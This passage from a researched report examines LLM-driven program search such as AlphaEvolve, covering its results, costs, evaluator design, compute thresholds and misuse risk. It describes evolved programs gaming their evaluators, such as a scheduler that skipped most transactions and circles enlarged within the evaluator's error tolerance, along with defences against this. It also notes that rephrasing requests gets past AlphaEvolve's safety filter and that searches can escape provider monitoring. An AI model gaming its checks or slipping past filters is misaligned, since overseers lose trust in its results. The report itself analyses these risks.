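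Some of the rise may also reflect familiarity with the puzzles. While verifying Gemini 3 Deep Think, Chollet and colleagues gave it grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model still used the correct ARC colours for the numbers, which strongly suggests that its training data contained a lot of ARC material. Keeping the test puzzles hidden stops a model from memorising their answers but not from training on many similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues can't say how much this helped.

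### AlphaEvolve at work inside Google

Unlike a contest, which tests a search on prepared problems, production use shows whether the resulting programs are worth running. The most detailed reports of production use are about AlphaEvolve, and Novikov and colleagues describe four uses of it inside Google.

The best documented is job scheduling in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve started from the rule Google was already using to choose a machine for each job, and evolved a replacement. For a job that would take a fraction c of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the new rule gives the machine the score

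−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule prefers machines on which the job uses up both resources at the same rate. Suppose that a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 8 GB free scores −3, while one with 4 processors and 40 GB free scores −5.8. The first is a better fit, because the second would be left with a lot of memory and few processors to use it.

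Google tested the rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it everywhere. Google's measurements after deployment show that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. The baseline is good because it is the rule Google's engineers had been relying on. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the figure.

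A 0.7% improvement is valuable mainly because Google is so large. It amounts to 7,000 machines for every million, so a firm with a thousand machines would gain only seven.

The second use is in training Gemini. Chips multiply large matrices by dividing them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing the tile size, scoring candidates by their running times on real chips. Google collected matrix shapes from actual use and kept half of them out of the search. The operation ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with one written by experts, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google also reports that the search took days, compared with months of engineering for earlier rules.

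Speeding up this operation by 23% cut training time by only 1%, which implies that the operation took up about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. A 1% saving does little to speed up the next round of improvement, though the result is often presented as an AI system improving itself, which is literally true.

The evidence for the other two uses is weaker:

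- In a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits. Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. However, the software that processes chip designs at a later stage found the same simplification independently, so the search may have made no difference to the finished chip.
- AlphaEvolve also edited code that a compiler had already optimised, for a part of language models called attention. The main calculation became 32% faster and the steps around it 15% faster, for one particular model on GPUs. Human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs, but Novikov and colleagues do not claim that Google has deployed it.

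### Reports from the first year of use

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published an account of AlphaEvolve's first year. Inside Google, the system changed how the Spanner database reorganises its stored data, which reduced extra data writes by 20%. It also provided ideas for compiler changes that cut the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%. It found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of frequently used data, in two days instead of months.

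AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans the operation of electricity grids, raising the rate at which it found workable solutions from 14% to more than 88%. Google also used AlphaEvolve with the gene-sequencing company PacBio to reduce errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%.

The account also quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, on a chip circuit so efficient and counterintuitive that it went straight into the next generation of Google's chips. It gives no figures for the power or space saved, so readers can't tell how important the circuit is.

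Outside companies have reported results too. Some appear in the May account, and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, add others, mostly as statements from the customers:

| Organisation | Reported result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna, payments | model training twice as fast, with better quality | its existing training system |
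| FM Logistic, warehouses | routes 10.4% more efficient | its previous, already optimised routes |
| Coolblue, online shop | forecasting error down by over 5% | the forecast it was using |
| WPP, advertising | predictions 5–10% more accurate | its previous best models |
| Kinaxis, supply chains | accuracy measures up by over 22%, running time down by over 90% | its own mature algorithms, on benchmark data |
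| Schrödinger, chemistry software | simulations of molecules about four times as fast | not stated |

Professionals had already worked on most of these baseline programs, which makes the results more impressive than gains over a deliberately simple starting point. But the customers or Google made the measurements, and Google published them to promote a product. There is no sign that anyone else checked them.

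The percentages are also a poor guide to scale. FM Logistic reports saving over 15,000 kilometres a year, which it describes elsewhere as staff travel in a warehouse. If that is 10.4% of the total, staff had together been covering about 400 kilometres a day. The saving is useful, but it probably comes from one site rather than the whole company.

Klarna is one of the few companies to report the size of its search. It tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, or about one every five minutes. Coolblue needed only 200 iterations. Both searches were fairly small compared with that of Greenblatt's system, which tried thousands of programs on a single puzzle, but their candidates probably took much longer to score.

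None of these reports can show how often the method fails. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote or describe 16 organisations, and the page would look much the same whether 20 or 500 had tried AlphaEvolve. The study of 67 mathematical problems is more informative about the failure rate because it included the failures. The customer reports also don't compare AlphaEvolve with independent sampling, or with an engineer using the same language model for three weeks.

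In one of the 16, researchers at Old Dominion University used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that model how death rates rise with age. They report that after about 500 evaluations it rediscovered a formula from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". That may be true of the prompt and the starting program, but it is very unlikely to be true of Gemini, which generated the candidate programs and had probably been trained on text about the formula.

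Each of these tasks also had an automatic evaluator, and Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require experiments by hand. The evaluator can include much of what people know about the business. Coolblue's combined the error over the first seven days with the error over all 28, because the shop needs accurate forecasts for both periods to keep enough stock, and it heavily penalized underestimates of demand.

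## What a search costs and who can run one

Anyone who can write an evaluator and pay for the compute can now run a search of the kind that found new cap sets or rewrote Google's scheduling rule. Some writers on AI risk saw a danger in this well before such systems existed, because search might let people build powerful systems that they don't understand. Their argument has four steps:

1. Search can find capable programs.
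2. The person running it needs compute and an evaluator, but doesn't need to understand the solution.
3. Compute keeps getting cheaper.
4. Over time, then, more people become able to build powerful systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He thought that more computing power makes it easier to create AI by crude methods, without a deep understanding of intelligence, but that making AI safe requires that understanding. He summed up the general worry in a joke he called Moore's Law of Mad Science, which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months.

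Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that hardware can partly substitute for clever software. Faster computers therefore reduce the skill needed to build AI, and they may encourage people to use brute-force methods such as genetic algorithms. He also discusses surplus hardware, often called a hardware overhang. If the right program arrives late, existing computers may already be fast enough to run a great many copies of it.

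The argument is weak for searches that start from scratch. If such a search needs anything like the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP, nobody can run one, and moderately cheaper compute won't change that. The argument is much more plausible for searches that use a trained language model.

### The price of one search

In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, an evolutionary search with 8,000 proposals used 194 million tokens on average, or about 24,000 per proposal. Peng and colleagues give the list price of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The search would therefore cost $29 if every token were input and $116 if every token were output. Evolutionary prompts are long and most replies are fairly short, so the true figure is probably nearer the lower end. The table also includes two Gemini models, at the prices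 in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*:

| Model | All input | 80% input | All output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | $29 | $42 | $91 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $29 | $47 | $116 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $291 | $582 | $1,746 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | $388 | $776 | $2,328 |

These are rough estimates, because Oved and colleagues counted the tokens in runs that used GPT-5 mini. Another model might reason at greater length or need more proposals to find an equally good program.

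Caching could bring the bill below $29. When a prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its work on that text. DeepSeek charges $0.003 per million tokens for reused text, a fiftieth of the normal price. Chen and colleagues designed FrugalEvo's prompts to take advantage of this, putting the unchanging instructions first, then the best programs, which change slowly, and then randomly chosen programs and the latest feedback.

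Independent sampling can also save money because Google charges half price for Gemini requests that can wait in a batch. A user can send independent samples all at once, while an evolutionary search has to finish each generation before it can produce the next.

These prices include little of the cost of training the model. Processing 194 million tokens with the 100-billion-parameter model from the first section takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, while training that model took 150,000 times as much. The ratio in dollars is similar. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. That is over 100,000 times the $47 in the table.

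This makes the second step of the argument somewhat misleading, because the model already contains much of the expertise that a user with $47 does not need to have.

### Whether search is getting cheaper

Hardware does get cheaper. At the rate that Shulman and Bostrom observed, a dollar buys about 29 times as much compute after ten years. But people who run searches mostly buy tokens, and Google's token prices have gone up with each new generation of models:

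| Gemini line | Older model, input / output | Newer model, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 2.5: $0.10 / $0.40 | 3.5: $0.30 / $2.50 |
| Flash | 2.5: $0.30 / $2.50 | 3.5: $1.50 / $9.00 |
| Pro | 2.5: $1.25 / $10.00 | 3.1: $2.00 / $12.00 |

The price of a result matters more than the price of a token, and it has probably fallen. Gideoni and colleagues gave each search method a $20 budget for circle packing with Gemini 2.5 models, and the best reached a total radius of 2.63598. FrugalEvo reached 2.63599 for $0.55 with GLM-5.3 and its smaller Flash version, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chen and colleagues put the average cost of two systems that use teams of agents at about $50.

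This comparison exaggerates the fall in price when it puts it at 36-fold. The $0.55 covers one run up to the point where it found its best packing, but there were three runs, each with a budget of $1. The earlier searches may also have found their best packings long before they had spent $20. Solutions to this well-known problem may have been in the newer models' training data. Better models and search methods probably account for more of the real saving than cheaper chips do.

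Costs also vary enormously between tasks, and a run of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $22,000.

### Free software and open models

The software for running a search is free. OpenEvolve is open source, and Peng et al. and Chen et al. have published their systems' code. Simple methods such as Hill Sampling do well enough that a competent programmer could probably write a usable system in a day or two.

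Access to the models matters more. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user can run such a model on rented or private hardware, and the developer can't withdraw it or see what the user does with it. Hill Sampling's best circle packing took 36 GPU-hours with a 20-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $108 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

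Open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, but not by much. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. FrugalEvo provides a more direct test, because Chen and colleagues ran it both with two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and with the GLM pair. The table gives averages over three runs:

| Task | GPT-5.6 pair, $2 per run | GLM-5.3 pair, $1 per run |
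|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63599 | 2.63542 |
| Signal filtering | 0.778 | 0.784 |
| Heilbronn problem, triangle | 0.0348 | 0.0346 |
| Heilbronn problem, 13 points in a convex region | 0.0275 | 0.0308 |
| Ratio of distances (lower is better) | 4.1658 | 4.1658 |

The GLM pair did about as well with half the money. With other search systems, the choice of model sometimes mattered more. ShinkaEvolve averaged 2.631 on circle packing with GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.505 with GLM-5.3, although the budgets again differed. All five problems also have short solutions and fast evaluators. On harder problems, a weaker model may never produce the right idea, as happened with the cheap model on Nikodym sets.

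### AlphaEvolve as a commercial service

Google Cloud began selling AlphaEvolve to all its customers on 9 July 2026. Each user needs a licence for Gemini Enterprise, the company's AI service for businesses, and any tier is accepted, including a trial, according to Google Cloud's *Install and Configure AlphaEvolve*. In a January 2026 price list for British public bodies, Google Cloud (2026) listed these licences at $7 to $60 per user per month, depending on the edition. Google has since introduced an edition with no subscription charge, in which customers pay for the tokens, computing and storage they use, according to eWeek's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock*.

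The licence is probably a small part of the total. A Google tutorial explains that customers also pay for each candidate the service generates. It doesn't give the price, and InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that the launch announcement doesn't either. If the charge is close to Gemini's token prices, a search with 8,000 candidates would cost several hundred dollars.

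The AlphaEvolve tutorial takes about an hour and requires basic Python but no GPU or background in evolutionary computation. Its first search scores ten candidate programs for packing circles. Google supplies the evaluator and the starting program, which are the hard parts of most real projects, so the tutorial makes AlphaEvolve look easier to use than it usually is.

AlphaEvolve is for customers who already have a working program and want a better one. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* says that the starting code should already work, and that the service doesn't turn plain-language descriptions or broken code into working programs. The overview also calls AlphaEvolve unsuitable for standard problems such as linear programming, where existing algorithms give exact answers.

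Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* limits a search to 100,000 programs, 30 at a time, over at most seven days. To reach 100,000 in that time, the service and the customer together would have to generate and score each program in about three minutes. If each program takes ten minutes, a search can finish only about 30,000. A customer can run 30 such searches at once in each of three regions, so these limits are unlikely to constrain a small user.

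Customers also get strong models. Searches created from 26 October 2026 use Gemini 4 Argon by default, which is from the same generation as the models in Google DeepMind's quantum computing work. The default was Gemini 2.5 Flash until late June.

### What a sound evaluator requires

AlphaEvolve generates programs, but the customer has to score them. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* leaves the design of the evaluator to the customer, because it depends on knowledge of the customer's own field. The requirements in Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* are strict:

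- The evaluator must produce a score for every candidate with no human involvement.
- The same program should always get the same score.
- The score must rise whenever a program really gets better.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because whoever writes the scoring function has to know what counts as progress in programs that nobody has written yet, including bad ones. Google Cloud also advises against scores with only a few possible values, since they give the search too little guidance, which is the needle-in-a-haystack problem from the second section.

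Google suggests a method for people who can recognise a better solution but can't write a formula for it. An expert looks at many pairs of outputs and picks the better one in each. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then learns to predict those choices, typically in a form such as

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

where s is a weighted sum of measurable features of an output. After that, the evaluator can calculate s for any candidate without the expert.

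This method lets people who can recognise a solution produce a working evaluator, so search can serve somewhat more people and problems. However, the formula is reliable only for outputs similar to those the expert saw, and a long search favours candidates with extreme scores, which are often unlike anything in the original pairs. Google warns against scoring candidates directly with a language model because this is slow, noisy and open to exploitation.

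Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists ways to stop programs from exploiting the evaluator. The evaluator should reject programs that use certain risky functions or change code outside the permitted area. It should run each program twice to check that the output is the same, and treat an answer that arrives within microseconds as suspicious. Customers should keep the scoring code hidden from the model and retest the winning programs on new data.

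These precautions are sensible, but they probably would not have caught the scheduler that skipped 297 of 300 transactions. It needed no forbidden functions, it could give the same answer every time, and its trick would have worked as well on new data. Only a test that every transaction appears in the schedule would have caught it, and somebody has to think of that test. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends separate checks that a solution meets its constraints, but only the customer can know what those constraints are.

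Exploits can be subtle even on standard problems. FrugalEvo reached its record circle packing, with a total radius of 2.635996, partly by enlarging the circles slightly within the evaluator's error tolerance. The previous best was 2.635983, so the improvement may well be smaller than the error it exploits.

InfoQ quotes a practitioner who studied such systems and concluded that their results almost always depend on very well designed environments, although the language models get most of the attention. This is consistent with the experience of customers such as JetBrains, which makes programming tools. A director there says that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

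Language models may also reduce the expertise needed to build an evaluator. Google recommends using an ordinary coding agent to debug the evaluator before a search begins, and the agent could also write much of it. This helps most with the programming, because the user must still be able to judge whether the evaluator is sound.

### The advantages of large organisations

Large organisations can afford slower evaluators than individuals can. Suppose that a search scores 8,000 candidates, and that an ordinary processor costs 10 cents an hour and a GPU costs $3:

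| Time to score one candidate | Total time | Cost on a processor | Cost on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.2 hours | $0.22 | $7 |
| 10 minutes | 1,333 hours | $133 | $4,000 |
| 1 hour | 8,000 hours | $800 | $24,000 |
| 100 hours | 800,000 hours | $80,000 | $2.4 million |

Chen and colleagues find that the language model is often the largest expense in searches like theirs, and this holds for problems such as circle packing. But when scoring a program takes ten minutes on a GPU, the evaluator costs far more than the model. Google Cloud recommends keeping each evaluation below about ten minutes and using a quick first test to reject weak candidates. Few others have the alternative available to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, researchers there connected AlphaEvolve to Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, and tested many candidates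 in parallel.

This matters most for the kind of search that people worry about, which is the search for better ways to train language models. The evaluator has to train a language model with each candidate method. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 240 billion tokens takes about 10^22 FLOP, so 8,000 candidates would take 8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the estimate for training GPT-4. Only a few companies can afford that. Somebody with $24,000 could train a tiny model for an hour with each candidate, but a method that works well on tiny models may not work on large ones.

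A bigger budget also allows more runs. FunSearch found its record cap set in about 3% of runs, and at that rate 100 runs have a 94% chance of at least one success. Extra runs help less when most runs succeed, and they added very little on many of the tasks that Oved and colleagues studied.

Large AI companies have other advantages. They can use their strongest models before anyone else, and they employ experts whose hints improve results considerably. They also gain more from each success, because they run the improved program on far more machines.

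These are good reasons to expect that search will not help individuals catch up with large companies. But Yudkowsky's joke is about the least capable person who can do serious damage, and that person doesn't need to catch up with Google. If some dangerous program is short and a fast evaluator can recognise it, more people can afford to find it as the price of search falls, however far ahead the leaders are. A large company's lead would help only if the company used it to find the weaknesses such a program would exploit and fix them first. The advantages of large organisations matter much more for building a generally capable AI system, where evaluation is slow and expensive.

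### What compute thresholds count

Several laws require extra oversight of AI models based on their training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

A search with 194 million tokens is far too small to approach this number. At 4 × 10^19 FLOP, it would take about 260,000 such searches to reach 10^25. But even 260,000 searches wouldn't count, because using a model is not training it. The effect on different kinds of search varies:

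- A search that changes only programs, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, adds no training compute.
- A search such as SOAR also retrains the model, and that does count. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, however, somebody who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 50,000 times as much as the search in the price example.
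- A search for a better learning algorithm can produce a model that needs less compute to train. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer can match today's 10^25-FLOP model with about 10^24 FLOP and stay under the threshold.

The Act counts the compute for generating synthetic training data as well as for training and fine-tuning. A company that uses search to write training examples for its next model would therefore have to include much of the search's compute. It is less clear how much of the compute used on discarded candidates counts when the search is for a new architecture or learning algorithm.

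The threshold still covers many searches indirectly, because the strongest language models are generally the most useful for search and their developers have to consider how people might misuse them. The Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk on grounds such as its capabilities and number of users. These powers help much less against a dangerous program found with an ordinary model than against a dangerous model.

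Researchers disagree about what to do instead. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is a good first filter, since developers can measure it before they release a model, but that regulators should then look at what the model can do. The same year, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk is weak and changing, partly because models can do better with more compute at the time of use. She favoured thresholds that adjust over time and take other measures of risk into account. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies rather than individual models. Their proposal would cover the companies that develop the most advanced AI, for instance those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research.

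Capability tests are probably the most useful of these for program search, provided the testers also run searches. A model that fails a dangerous task in one attempt may succeed within 8,000, which an attacker could buy for less than $100. Rules based on a company's spending would miss that attacker, though they would cover the large searches that only rich developers can run.

Companies that host models could watch for dangerous searches. AlphaEvolve has a safety filter that rejects some problem descriptions and candidate programs. The filter also blocks harmless work, and Google Cloud advises customers whose requests are rejected to remove "security-sensitive phrases" and shorten error messages. Since the evaluator runs on the customer's computer, Google sees the candidate programs and their scores but may not see what the scores measure. Customers with confidential code like this arrangement,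 but it would also suit someone with a harmful goal.

A person who runs an open-weight model on rented chips doesn't have to send requests to the model's developer. The company that rents out the chips could look for unusually large jobs, but a search that takes a few GPU-days looks much like any other small customer's work.
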